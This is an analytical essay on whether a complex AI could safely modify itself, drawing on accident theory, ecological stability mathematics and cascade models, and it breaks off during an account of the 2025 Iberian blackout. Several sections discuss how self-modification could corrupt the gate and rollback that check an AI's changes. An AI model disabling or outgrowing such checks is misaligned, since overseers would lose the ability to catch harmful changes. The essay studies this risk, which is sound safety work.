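# Complexity, self-regulation and self-modification: can a highly integrated AI safely change itself?

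## What the claim says and the ideas it rests on

A self-modifying AI changes its own code, the numbers it has learned, or the layout of its parts. Computer scientists discussed such machines long before anyone could build one. In 1966 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a stronger one. The mathematician John von Neumann thought that this ability depends on complexity. He wrote that automata above some critical size can build automata more complex than themselves, while those below it can build only simpler ones. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of the idea, quotes both men.

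The study of industrial accidents suggests the opposite. Investigators of failures in power plants and aircraft often find that several small faults combined in a way nobody had foreseen. If complexity causes such failures in machines whose design stays fixed, a very complex machine that keeps modifying itself seems risky.

### Two claims and a missing premise

This worry contains two claims. The failure claim is that a system with more interacting processes has more ways to fail, and that its failures spread faster. (A process here means any part that runs and affects other parts, such as a program, a controller, or a circuit inside a neural network.) The self-modification claim is that a very complex AI therefore could not safely change its own architecture.

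The "therefore" follows only if the system's means of checking itself do not keep pace with its complexity. This is the checking premise. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 changes to itself, of which 10% would do harm, and its gate, the check that accepts or rejects each change, misses one harmful change in ten. Ten harmful changes get in. If the system becomes more complex and 20% of its proposals would do harm, the same gate lets in twenty. If the gate also improves, so that it misses only one in twenty, the number falls back to ten. Most of the real disagreement is about whether the checking premise is true.

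No engineer can reduce the chance of harm to zero, so "safely" has to mean that harmful changes are rare and that someone can undo them in time. Undoing a change by returning to an earlier version is called rollback. A mediocre gate may be good enough if rollback is quick and the harm is small, but even a very good gate may not be enough if one bad change can disable it.

People also confuse size, complexity and integration. Size is the number of parts. Complexity here means how much the parts affect one another in ways that are hard to foresee. Integration is how strongly and directly each part depends on the others. A warehouse of unconnected computers is large but neither complex nor integrated. A mechanical watch is small and highly integrated, since one jammed wheel stops all the others, but it is not very complex, because a watchmaker can trace how each part affects the rest.

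Self-regulation is different from self-modification. A thermostat regulates a room: it corrects the temperature and stays the same thermostat. It would modify itself only if it rewired its own circuit. Much of the evidence about complex systems concerns automatic controls that failed, which bears directly on the failure claim and only indirectly on self-modification. (Yampolskiy uses the term "self-modification" more narrowly, for changes that merely disguise a program's code, as some computer viruses do. He calls useful changes self-improvement.)

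### What an AI could change

Most current AI systems consist of a neural network with ordinary software around it. The network is a large collection of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products, applies a fixed rule to the sum, and passes on the result. For example, a unit with inputs 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and −1 computes a sum of −2. During training, a program shows the network examples and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the network's errors. The large language models behind chatbots have billions of weights. People don't choose these weights by hand and can't tell what a single weight is for by looking at it.

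The architecture is how many layers a model has, which units feed which, and what operation each layer performs. Weights that work in one architecture are usually useless in a very different one, so a major change generally means training again, which makes it slow and expensive to try.

The harness is the ordinary code around the model. It determines what text the model receives, which tools it can use (such as web search or a way to run programs), and what information carries over from one step to the next. A model is called an agent when it works in a harness and takes a series of actions towards a goal. A programmer can read a harness line by line, run the old and new versions side by side, and restore the old one in seconds.

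The self-modification claim literally covers only architecture, but the reasoning behind it doesn't depend on any special feature of architectures. If complexity prevents changes to an architecture from being checked, it should do the same for changes to weights and harnesses, so evidence about those is relevant too. Not all of it is equally relevant, since an agent that safely rewrites its harness gives little evidence about whether it could safely edit its weights.

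### What the arithmetic supports

The failure claim seems plausible at first largely because pairs and states multiply much faster than parts. Each of *n* parts can pair with *n* − 1 others, and counting each pair only once gives *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Ten parts make 45 pairs, 100 parts make 4,950, and 1,000 parts make 499,500. The number of states grows even faster. If every part is either on or off, each additional part doubles the number of states, so *n* parts have 2^*n* states, which is 1,024 for ten parts and about 1.3 × 10^30 for 100. Testing every state of a 100-part system at a billion states per second would take about 40 trillion years.

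These are counts of possible interactions, most of which are harmless. Suppose that one pair of parts in a million interacts harmfully. A system of 1,000 parts, all connected to each other, then has half a harmful pair on average, and one of 10,000 parts has about 50. But if each of the 10,000 parts is connected to only ten others, there are 50,000 connected pairs and the average falls to 0.05, which is lower than for the 1,000-part system. The harm comes from the links between parts, and designers have a lot of control over those links. For instance, they can make a system modular, with strong interaction within groups of parts and weak interaction between them.

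Reliability engineers do a different calculation. In a chain, the whole works only if every part works. If parts fail independently, their reliabilities multiply, so adding parts makes failure more likely. If each part works 99.9% of the time, a chain of 100 parts works 0.999^100 of the time, or about 90%, and a chain of 1,000 works only about 37% of the time.

Backups reverse the effect. If each of the 1,000 parts has a second copy that fails independently of the first, both copies fail together one time in a million (0.001 × 0.001), and the whole chain works about 99.9% of the time. It is far more reliable even though it has twice as many parts. This improvement depends on the copies failing independently. If one failure in ten strikes both copies at once, because they share a power line or a software bug, a pair fails about once in 10,000 times and the chain works only about 90% of the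 time.

The chain calculation also applies to a sequence of changes over time. An AI that makes 1,000 changes to itself, each with a 99.9% chance of doing no harm, has about a 37% chance of avoiding harm altogether. A gate that is very reliable for any single change can therefore be inadequate for a system that changes itself constantly. Rollback serves the same purpose as the second copy in the chain, provided that the harmful change has not also damaged the means of detecting it.

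### Normal accidents

The best-known argument that some systems will eventually fail, however well people run them, comes from the American sociologist Charles Perrow. He developed it after writing a paper for the presidential commission on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. *Accidents, Normal* (Perrow, 2001) sorts systems by their interactive complexity and their coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that operators did not plan or cannot see, because the parts sit close together, share a common supply, or feed back on one another. The opposite is a linear system, in which effects follow a visible sequence. A tightly coupled system has little slack, its steps must happen in a fixed order, and trouble in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in.

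| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dam | Nuclear power plant |
| Loose coupling | Assembly line | University |

Perrow's concern is systems that combine complex interactions with tight coupling. In such systems, small failures can interact in ways nobody anticipated and set off a cascade of further failures. He calls this a system accident, or a "normal" one, meaning that the possibility is built into the system, not that it happens often. Dams and universities each have only one of the two features. A dam is tightly coupled, so nobody may be able to stop a break, but everyone can see why it happened. A university is full of unplanned interactions, but it can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision next term.

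Three Mile Island is his model case. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the trouble began at about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, when the main pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically. Pressure in the reactor's cooling loop rose, and a relief valve opened to lower it. The valve then stuck open, and cooling water escaped as steam. A light on the control panel showed that the power holding the valve open had gone off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut.

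Backup pumps had meanwhile started, as they should, but closed valves blocked their water, and tags on the control panel covered the lights that would have shown this. The operators took about eight minutes to discover the closed valves, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*. The plant also had no instrument for the water level over the reactor core, so the staff relied on the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the same loop. They cut back the emergency cooling water because that tank seemed in danger of filling up. The core overheated, and more than half of it melted.

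Perrow counts four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them on its own. The accident was also largely a failure of self-regulation. The automatic shutdown worked, but the relief valve and the backup pumps both started correctly and then contributed to the accident.

In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), Perrow concluded that "the complexity of systems outruns all controls", which is more or less the checking premise in general form. But the same article contains good evidence against it. In September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio faced the same kind of stuck valve as at Three Mile Island and also cut back the cooling water. They avoided a similar accident, partly because the plant was running at about 9% of capacity. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley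 Authority, a public power company, described much the same sequence of events in a memo that reached the regulator that November. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which built the reactors, wrote an internal warning after Davis-Besse. It circulated within the company for nineteen months, and the plants received it only after Three Mile Island.

So people had foreseen the interaction. Perrow answers that warnings are everywhere and people can tell which ones mattered only in hindsight. US plants were then sending the regulator about 2,000 event reports a year, and the regulator had no reasonable system for analysing them. This is a fair point about organisations in the 1970s, but it is weaker than the one in his conclusion because it attributes the problem to people's limited capacity to read and rank reports, which better tools might overcome.

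Perrow's later work narrows the theory further. He says that system accidents are rare and that preventable accidents caused by component failure are vastly more common. He does not count Bhopal, Chernobyl or the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* as system accidents. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) recalls that in 1984 he expected a major nuclear disaster within a decade. Chernobyl followed in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, but he attributes both to bad management and says complexity and coupling only added to the damage. By his definition, a normal accident happens even though everyone was trying very hard to be safe. This makes the theory hard to test, because investigators nearly always find someone who was not trying hard enough.

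Perrow also reports that complexity often falls as a technology matures. The jet engine is simpler in his sense than the earlier piston engine, and air traffic controllers used separation rules and narrow flight lanes to loosen their system's coupling. He says most systems that began as complex and tightly coupled found some way to become less so. Anyone who argues that more capable AI must be more interactively complex has to explain why AI would be an exception.

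Perrow's point about safety devices is harder to answer. A backup, an alarm or an automatic valve is one more part, with its own links to the rest of the system. In *Normal Accidents*, the 1984 book that made the theory famous, he argues that ordinary precautions can create new kinds of accident by adding complexity. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. The political scientist Scott Sagan, who studied near misses with US nuclear weapons, went further and argued that redundant safety devices may do more harm than good. The same objection applies to a self-modifying AI's gate. The gate is also a process that can fail, and a system that extends its gate to match its own growth adds more parts to do the checking.

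### The reply from high-reliability organisations

Some organisations run complex, tightly coupled technology and almost never have a serious accident. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study them in the mid-1980s, according to *Advancing Organizational Reliability* by Roberts, one of the group's founders. *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* (La Porte and Consolini, 1991) draws on fieldwork at the US air traffic control system, the Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers, and a Californian electricity company with a nuclear plant, all of which were far more reliable than organisation theory predicted. The Berkeley researchers and their successors credit constant training, close attention to small errors, and safety goals shared at every level.

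Perrow saw a dilemma with no clear solution in systems that are both tightly coupled and complex. Tight coupling calls for central command because there is no time to consult, but complex interactions call for local judgement because only the person next to the machine can make sense of what is happening. High-reliability organisations also seem to have an answer to this, which is to alternate between the two. People follow the chain of command in routine work, but in an emergency whoever understands the problem decides, whatever their rank.

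Sagan tested both theories against his record of nuclear near misses and, by Perrow's account, found high-reliability theory inadequate. But much of the disagreement is over the word "inevitable", and the two sides are closer than they sound. A plant with a one-in-1,000 chance of a system accident each year has about a 97% chance of going thirty years without one, and anyone who studied it would find a highly reliable organisation. A hundred such plants should expect about three accidents over the same period, so both theories can be right about them. In practice, the accident rate and how far good checking can lower it matter more than whether accidents are "inevitable".

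### The argument applied to AI

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, applied the argument to software that rewrites itself, when he knew of no working program that could keep getting better at improving itself. Several of the obstacles he lists concern whether such improvement is possible, and three concern whether it would be safe.

One is the accumulation of bugs. Tests tend to reveal errors that hurt performance, but an error that doesn't is very hard to find. It passes into the next version, and later errors build on it, much as mutations accumulate in a biological lineage. Yampolskiy expects that a critical mass of such errors could make the software malfunction, misjudge the quality of its successors, or break down completely. Misjudging successors is the most worrying outcome, because it means the errors have affected the check that decides which versions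 to accept. But the argument assumes that old errors are not removed as fast as new ones arrive. Programmers also find old bugs and replace old modules, and a system that can rewrite its code can presumably do some of this too.

Yampolskiy also argues that "no change is strictly an improvement" and that every change gains in some areas and loses in others. This is a real difficulty for a general-purpose system. It may have to compare a version of itself that is better at chess with one that is better at poker, and a gate can only reject losses that it measures. But the claim is too strong as a universal statement, and it is hard to reconcile with his own definition of improvement, which includes a program that gives the same answers as before with less computing. His example is an optimising compiler, a program that speeds up other programs, applied to its own code. It might gain 20% on the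 first pass, 3% on the second and nothing after a few more, without breaking anything.

Yampolskiy comes closest to the checking premise with what he calls the Munchausen obstacle, after the baron who lifted himself out of a swamp. As a system grows more complex, it may need exponentially more intelligence to understand itself, so a system that fully understands itself at first could lose that understanding by improving. Yampolskiy offers this as a possibility and illustrates it by saying that a squirrel cannot understand a squirrel's brain, but he doesn't derive or measure the effect. It is also unclear whether a gate needs complete self-understanding. Yampolskiy suspects that proving a slightly altered program safe may be easier than proving a new one safe from scratch.

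Turchin, who writes on catastrophic risks from AI, built on this survey to make an argument about testing. He argues that because the number of a system's internal states grows exponentially with its number of variables, a more complex AI will need exponentially more testing for hidden failure modes, or it will pick up more bugs with each round of self-improvement and become unreliable. He adds that even a simple comparison can take a lot of testing, since confirming that a new chess program is 1% better than the old one takes more than 10,000 games. That is a separate point, because the number of games depends on how small the gain is and hardly at all on how many parts the program has. The exponential estimate holds if a tester has to check every state, but practical tests sample a system's behaviour.

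Turchin still expected self-improvement to bring enormous gains. He thought a cautious AI would prefer small, low-level changes and would edit a copy of itself, since a program that overwrites the code it is running may crash, and he wanted the AI to be able to return to the original if the new code went wrong. To estimate the gains, he listed about thirty kinds of improvement, from faster chips to better learning methods, and supposed that each would only double the system's power, which multiplies to a gain of about a billion times. He called this conservative, but it assumes that the gains are independent and multiply freely. That assumption is the one most likely to fail in a highly integrated system, where a change to one part disturbs the others.

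## When more connections make a network unstable

A disturbance to one part of a system can die away or grow, depending on how strongly the parts affect one another, and mathematicians can calculate the threshold fairly exactly. Much of the early work was about ecosystems. Ecologists had long believed that communities with many species and many links between them are the most stable, a view that Dunne's *Diversity/Complexity/Stability* traces back to at least 1880. Around 1970, some simple models suggested the opposite.

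### May's condition

A system is in equilibrium when nothing in it changes. The equilibrium is stable if the system returns to it after a small push, as a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl, and unstable if a small push makes the system move further and further away, like a marble balanced on an upturned bowl.

Two parts that are each stable alone can become unstable when linked. Let *x* and *y* be the distance of each part from its equilibrium value, and suppose that each part alone would return at a rate equal to that distance. With links of strength *a* and *b*, *x* changes at the rate −*x* + *ay* and *y* at the rate −*y* + *bx*. Any disturbance is a mixture of two patterns, which grow or shrink at rates called eigenvalues, here −1 + √(*ab*) and −1 − √(*ab*). If both links have strength 0.5, the eigenvalues are −0.5 and −1.5, so both patterns shrink and the system is stable. If both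 have strength 2, the first eigenvalue is +1, so small disturbances grow.

Mark Gardner of the University of Illinois tried this with more parts, under the guidance of Ross Ashby, a pioneer of the study of feedback and control. Gardner (1968), in *Critical Degenerateness in Large Linear Systems*, had a computer generate random systems of two to ten parts. Every part was stable by itself, and he varied how many of the possible links were missing. In the smaller systems, stability became gradually more likely as he took links away. With ten parts there was almost a cliff edge. If fewer than about 85% of the links were missing, the system was almost certainly unstable, and if more were missing it was almost certainly stable. (He had to rely on samples. By his estimate, checking every ten-part system of this kind would have taken his computer about 10^94 years.)

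Gardner also pointed out that links can cause instability only if they form a loop. When all the influence runs one way, the first part settles, then the next, and so on, however strong the links are.

Gardner and Ashby published the threshold in 1970. Two years later the physicist Robert May derived a formula for it that holds for large systems. He described a system of *S* parts by a matrix, a table with *S* rows and *S* columns. The number in row *i* and column *j* is the effect of a small change in part *j* on the rate at which part *i* changes. May put −1 in every cell on the diagonal, where a part meets itself, so that each part alone would return to equilibrium. He gave each of the other cells a random number with probability *C* and a zero otherwise. The random numbers were as likely to be positive as negative, with a typical size (a standard deviation) of σ. A large system of this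 kind is almost certainly stable if

σ√(*SC*) < 1

and almost certainly unstable if the left side is above 1. Here *S* is the number of parts, *C* is the share of possible links that exist, and σ is the typical strength of a link compared with a part's own tendency to return.

Allesina and Tang (2012) explain this geometrically in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*. The eigenvalues of a large random system are complex numbers that fill a disc centred on −1 with radius σ√(*SC*). Only the real part of an eigenvalue determines growth, so the system is stable if the whole disc lies to the left of zero. The square root appears because influences with random signs partly cancel, so a hundred random pushes add up to about ten times one push.

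With *S* = 100 and *C* = 0.1, ten other parts affect each part on average, and σ must stay below 1/√10, or about 0.32. With *S* = 400 and the same *C*, forty others affect each part and the limit falls to about 0.16. If the 400-part system instead keeps ten links per part (*C* = 0.025), the limit is still 0.32. Stability in this model therefore depends on how many others affect each part and how strongly, not on size alone.

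The model also shows how quickly parts must correct themselves to keep the network stable. If each part returns to equilibrium at rate *d* instead of 1, the stability condition becomes σ√(*SC*) < *d*. A system with four times as many links per part therefore needs parts that correct themselves twice as fast. This requirement rises much more slowly than the exponential growth that Yampolskiy and Turchin feared, but they were writing about understanding and testing a system, which is far harder than damping a disturbance.

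### Real networks are not random

Large ecosystems with many links can last for a long time despite May's condition. Ecologists have mostly concluded that they can because they differ from his random matrices.

Allesina and Tang took May's model and changed only how the effects pair up. Foxes reduce the number of rabbits, while rabbits increase the number of foxes, so the two effects have opposite signs. In the two-part example above, links of strength 2 and −2 make *ab* negative, so its square root is imaginary and both eigenvalues have a real part of −1. After a push, the system swings back and forth, and the swings die away. Two effects with the same sign reinforce each other.

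With a connectance *C* of 0.1 and a typical strength of 0.5, Allesina and Tang calculate that a random network fails the stability condition once it has 41 parts. That threshold rises to 303 if the two effects in every pair have opposite signs, and drops to 15 if they have matching signs, with some pairs mutually helpful and others mutually harmful. A review, *Stability of Ecological Systems* (2023), gives a more general condition, σ√(*SC*)(1 + ρ) < *d*, where ρ is the correlation between the two effects in each pair. A correlation of −0.5 allows four times as many parts as no correlation.

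Measured food webs seem to have some of this protection. *No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems* attributes the random theory's failure partly to a negative correlation between paired effects and partly to a mix of many weak links and a few strong ones.

Engineers often use opposite-sign pairs. A heater warms a room, and as the temperature rises, the thermostat turns the heater down. So an engineer can add many such links without making a system less stable, at least in the model. However, May's equations have no delays, and a thermostat that responds to the temperature from an hour ago will overshoot. The equations also apply only to small disturbances near an equilibrium, and Allesina and Tang accept that ecosystems probably operate far from equilibrium.

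A non-random structure doesn't guarantee stability either. When Allesina and Tang arranged their opposite-sign pairs like a realistic food web, using one standard model of who eats whom, the largest network that was stable at least half the time shrank from 314 species to 149.

For a system that modifies itself, the assumption of random assembly matters more than the exact threshold. May's matrices model links added without regard to their effect on the whole. An AI that added connections to itself this way would probably cross the threshold eventually. But May's result wouldn't apply to an AI that kept only the changes that left it stable, because it would be selecting for stability, as engineers do and as extinction does in ecosystems. His mathematics supports the claim that unchecked growth leads to failure, but leaves open the premise about whether an AI can check its own changes.

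### What modularity can and cannot do

The usual remedy for too many links is modularity. *The Architecture of Complexity*, by the social scientist Herbert Simon (1962), gives the classic account of why it works. It imagines two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, who make watches of 1,000 parts each and are often interrupted by customers telephoning. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, then joins ten of those into a larger one, so he loses only the subassembly he is working on when interrupted. If there is a 1% chance of a call at each step, Tempus finishes about one attempt in 23,000, while Hora finishes about 90% of his subassemblies at the first try.

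Simon's other example is a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. It has 100^10 combinations, so a burglar would need about 5 × 10^19 tries on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar needs about 50 tries per dial, or 500 in all. Turchin's argument that testing must grow exponentially assumes that the parts of a system can't be checked one at a time. When they can, the total work is only the sum of the work for each part.

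Few systems separate that cleanly. Simon called the common case "nearly decomposable", meaning that the interactions between subsystems are weak but not negligible. Testing each subsystem alone will miss faults that arise from these interactions, the kind of fault Perrow worried about.

In May's model, arranging links in blocks can make a network more stable, but this benefit depends on the blocks being very small. May used Gardner and Ashby's computations to compare two ways of wiring twelve species with 15% of the possible links. Links spread at random gave almost no chance of stability, while about the same number arranged in three separate blocks of four gave a 35% chance. The stability threshold is not sharp in small systems, so a four-part block above it can still be stable by chance, and about 70% of them were. Large systems above the threshold are almost never stable. Moving links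 into blocks reduces the number of parts in each block and raises the share of possible links that exist there by the same factor, so *SC* and the limit on σ stay the same.

Removing links is different from moving them. If an engineer splits a 400-part system with 40 links per part into ten equal groups and deletes all the links between groups, each part keeps about four links and the limit on σ rises from 0.16 to 0.5. However, the system loses whatever the deleted links were doing. Grilli, Rogers and Allesina (2016), in *Modularity and stability in ecological communities*, analysed less extreme cases mathematically and found that modularity stabilises a network moderately, and only for some settings. Concentrating links between groups instead of within them can make a network far less stable.

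Dividing a network into separate blocks may not make failures less frequent, but it keeps a failure in one block from spreading to the others. In May's example, the chance that all three blocks are stable is only 35%, but the chance that at least one is stable is about 97%.

### How far a failure spreads

May's condition concerns small disturbances that grow or fade smoothly. Many failures are all-or-nothing, like a server going down, and a simpler calculation is more useful for these. If one failure can spread to *k* neighbours, each with probability *q*, it causes *R* = *kq* further failures on average, where *R* is the spread ratio. Each of those failures causes *R* more on average, so the expected size of the cascade, including the first failure, is 1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + …. If *R* is below 1, this sum equals 1/(1 − *R*). The table shows three cases with ten neighbours.

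| Chance of hitting each neighbour | Spread ratio *R* | Average cascade size | First failure goes no further |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 2 | 60% of the time |
| 9% | 0.9 | 10 | 39% of the time |
| 9.9% | 0.99 | 100 | 35% of the time |

Between the last two rows, the chance of hitting each neighbour rises by only a tenth, but the average cascade becomes ten times larger. An operator watching individual failures would hardly notice the change, because more than a third of failures still spread to no other part. A long record of harmless incidents is therefore weak evidence that a system is far from the danger point. Once *R* passes 1, some cascades still die out by chance, but others continue until there are no parts left to fail.

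The formula assumes that every part has the same number of neighbours, that failures strike independently, that no part gets hit twice, and that nobody repairs anything during the cascade. Assuming that no part gets hit twice is reasonable for small cascades in large networks with few short loops. *Sandpile Cascades on Interacting Tree-Like Networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2018) uses a more elaborate version of the same method for networks of that kind and cites evidence that power grids resemble them.

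The formula also does not include time. Whether a cascade takes a second or a day depends on how tightly the system is coupled, and an operator who has a day can lower *R* by disconnecting components. So the claim that failures spread "faster" in complex systems confuses how far they spread with how quickly.

More neighbours mean a higher *R* only if *q* stays the same, and *q* may change. When a power line fails, its load moves to other lines. If twenty lines share that load instead of ten, each takes half as much, and the chance that any one of them overloads may fall by much more than half. Extra connections can limit the spread of failures as well as contribute to it, and much of the later research is about which effect is stronger.

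### Two networks that depend on each other

The best-known case for the pessimistic answer is a model that Sergey Buldyrev, Shlomo Havlin and colleagues published in 2010. Their motivating example was the blackout across all of Italy on 28 September 2003. Power stations depended on a communication network for control, and that network depended on the stations for electricity. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) reviews the model.

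1. There are two networks, A and B, with the same number of nodes. Each node in A depends on one randomly chosen node in B, which depends on it in turn.
2. Some random share of the nodes in A fail.
3. Any node in A that has lost its connection to the largest surviving cluster of A also fails.
4. Every node in B whose partner has failed now fails, and so does any node in B that this cuts off from B's largest cluster.
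5. These failures return to A through the dependency links, and the process repeats until nothing more fails.

A single random network is hard to break up this way. If the average node has *k* links, a large cluster survives as long as more than 1/*k* of the nodes remain. For two fully dependent networks, the threshold is about 2.4554/*k*. As the initial damage increases, the large cluster in a single network shrinks smoothly towards nothing, but the coupled pair goes abruptly from a large working cluster to none. Close to the threshold, the damage grows very slowly for many rounds and then everything fails at once. Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* that a small intervention during this slow stage could stop the cascade before the final collapse.

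The effect varies greatly with how complete the dependence is. The table gives thresholds for random networks with an average of 2.5 links per node. The first and last rows come from the formulas, and the middle two come from near-threshold examples that Havlin and colleagues report.

| Dependence between the networks | Share of A that must fail for collapse |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| 20% of A on B, 75% of B on A | about 40% |
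| 70% of A on B, 60% of B on A | about 25% |
| Complete | about 2% |

Emergency power supplies are one way to move up this table, since a server with its own generator no longer depends on the local power station.

Havlin and colleagues also simulate a cascade on a map of Italy, using the real locations of power stations and servers and assigning each server to its nearest station. One station fails, which shuts down four servers. Three more servers then lose their connection to the main network, the stations that relied on them shut down, and eventually more than half of the system fails. People sometimes mistake this simulation for a reconstruction of what happened that night.

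### Why the engineers disagree

Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014) tested this conclusion in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, using a model of the Polish power grid with 2,383 nodes and 2,886 lines. Each node connects to about 2.4 lines on average, slightly below the 2.4554 that two randomly paired and fully dependent networks would need to hold together even without damage. The abstract model is therefore too harsh in some way for real grids.

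Korkali and colleagues compared a version of the Buldyrev model with three models that include some physics. In a real grid, electricity from a failed line takes other routes and may overload a line hundreds of miles away. Their physical models calculate these flows. The communication network reports overloads to a control centre, which can order generators and customers to cut back before the overloaded lines fail. The three models differ in what happens when one of the networks loses a node:

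- In the "ideal" model, communication nodes have batteries and keep working through a power cut.
- In the "non-ideal" one, a communication node may fail, with a probability equal to the share of local demand that has lost power.
- In the "vulnerable" one, the loss of a communication node immediately shuts down the generators and customers attached to it.

Korkali and colleagues knocked out 5% of the nodes at random and varied the share of grid nodes with a communication link. Every increase in coupling made the grid more robust in the ideal and non-ideal models, but less robust in the vulnerable model and the Buldyrev version. They call the vulnerable case unrealistic because industry standards exist to prevent that kind of dependence.

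The results differ because links do different things in the two kinds of model. In the Buldyrev model a dependency link can only transmit failure, so the best number of links is always zero. In the physical models a link also carries measurements and commands that stop cascades. I find the physical models more convincing as descriptions of infrastructure, since nobody would pay for a communication network that had no benefit.

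The physical models also assume, generously, that their control centre always chooses the best available action and can fail only by losing contact. It never acts on a wrong measurement or sends a harmful command, whereas in the Iberian blackout of 2025 automatic controls helped the failure spread.

The same distinction applies inside an AI system. A link that passes one process's output to another can carry errors, while a link that lets one process inspect and halt another can stop them. A count of connections doesn't distinguish between the two, so it can't show whether the system has become safer.

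### Better on average, worse at the extreme

Links that benefit the members of a network can also spread damage between them. Ormerod and Colbaugh (2006), in *Cascades of Failure and Extinction in Evolving Complex Systems*, simulated 100 agents, each with a fitness between 0 and 1. At every step, a shock of random size hit some of them, and any agent whose fitness was lower than the shock died. Agents could form alliances, which raised both partners' fitness but also passed on part of any shock that either one received.

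Alliances made the agents fitter on average and most disasters smaller. In one version of the simulation, events that killed fewer than a tenth of the agents rose from 25% of all extinction events to 73% once agents had about 50 alliances each. But events that killed more than nine-tenths of the agents also rose, from 0.98% to 2.74%. Under two other assumptions about the shocks, these near-total extinctions started out much rarer and became roughly twenty times more common.

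The result depends on how Ormerod and Colbaugh set up their model. Fitness can't exceed 1, so a single large shock can kill even the best-connected agent, and they say the pattern might change without this cap. But Brummitt and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a different model, where grains of sand land on the nodes of two networks, and a node with too many grains topples and passes them to its neighbours. Adding a few links between the networks made large cascades within either one less common, because each could offload sand onto the other, but it made cascades that were large in both more common.

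Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on whether the system can recover. An electricity company might accept a slightly higher chance of a national blackout in return for far fewer local ones, because it can restart the grid. In a self-modifying AI, rare large failures are the most likely to disable the gate or the means of rollback, and better average performance would not make up for that. Such failures would also be easy to miss in testing. If near-total failures make up 2.74% of events, there is about a 6% chance that 100 test events will include none. At 0.18%, the figure in one of the other versions, that chance is about 84%.

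### A few links carry much of the risk

The spread ratio treats all links alike, but links in real networks differ greatly. Valdez and colleagues describe simulations of the power grid of the United States and southern Canada in which only a small share of the transmission lines was especially vulnerable. The size of a cascade depended on how close the first failure was to those lines. They also describe a model of networks with a few heavily used hubs, in which a random failure rarely causes a cascade but the failure of the busiest hub does.

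In *An Interaction Model for Simulation and Mitigation of Cascading Failures*, Qi, Sun and Mei (2014) use records of past or simulated cascades to find the dangerous links. They divide each cascade into rounds and match each failure with its most likely cause in the round before, which lets them estimate how often one component's failure causes another's. They score each link by the number of failures it is expected to pass on, directly and indirectly. Grid operators could weaken the highest-scoring links, for example by blocking certain automatic switches from disconnecting a line.

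Near the danger point, a few such repairs can have a large effect. Suppose each part has ten neighbours and a spread ratio of 0.99, but one of its links transmits failure half the time and the other nine about 5% of the time each. Halving the risk on each part's riskiest link lowers the ratio to 0.74 and cuts the average cascade from 100 failures to about four. Most links in a complex system may therefore need little checking.

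Self-modification can make the map of key links outdated. The method of Qi and colleagues needs records of many cascades in the current system, and a change to the architecture can create a new key link that appears in none of the old records. A system that modifies itself would have to redraw the map after each major change, probably by simulating failures in a copy, and the new map would be only as accurate as the simulation.

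## Automatic controls that spread a failure: the Iberian grid and Amazon's cloud in 2025

Automatic controls helped spread two of the largest infrastructure failures of 2025. On 28 April, power plants in Spain disconnected to avoid damage from high voltage, and their disconnection raised the voltage further for the plants still connected. Mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power about half a minute after the first large disconnection. On 19 October, the software that maintains address records for Amazon's cloud left one record empty, and most services took more than fourteen hours to return to normal. Both are failures of self-regulation, but the Amazon case is closer to self-modification, because the software was rewriting a live configuration and had its own check that changes had to pass.

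### How Spain controlled its voltage

The main lines of the Spanish grid run at about 400 kilovolts (kV). Their voltage depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between generators and the electric and magnetic fields around lines and machines, and does no useful work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and supplying it raises the voltage. Long lines supply more than they absorb when they carry little current, so high voltage is a particular risk on mild, sunny days, when solar panels meet much of the demand locally.

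ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators to investigate the blackout. The panel published a 472-page final report in March 2026. According to its briefing on that report, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), Spain had several ways to absorb reactive power, and three of them fell short:

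- Conventional power stations had to follow a target for reactive power at least 75% of the time. Some did not, and the rules set no response time and no financial penalty.
- Wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output. A plant that absorbed 20 units while generating 100 megawatts (MW) would absorb 10 units at 50 MW, whatever the voltage was.
- Shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, could pull the voltage down, but operators had to switch them on by hand.

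Spain's grid also had very little safety margin for high voltage. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the final report, explains that Spain let its 400 kV grid reach 435 kV at times, while the usual European limit is 420 kV. Power plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service. The voltage could therefore reach the level at which some plants were allowed to disconnect while still being within Spain's limit.

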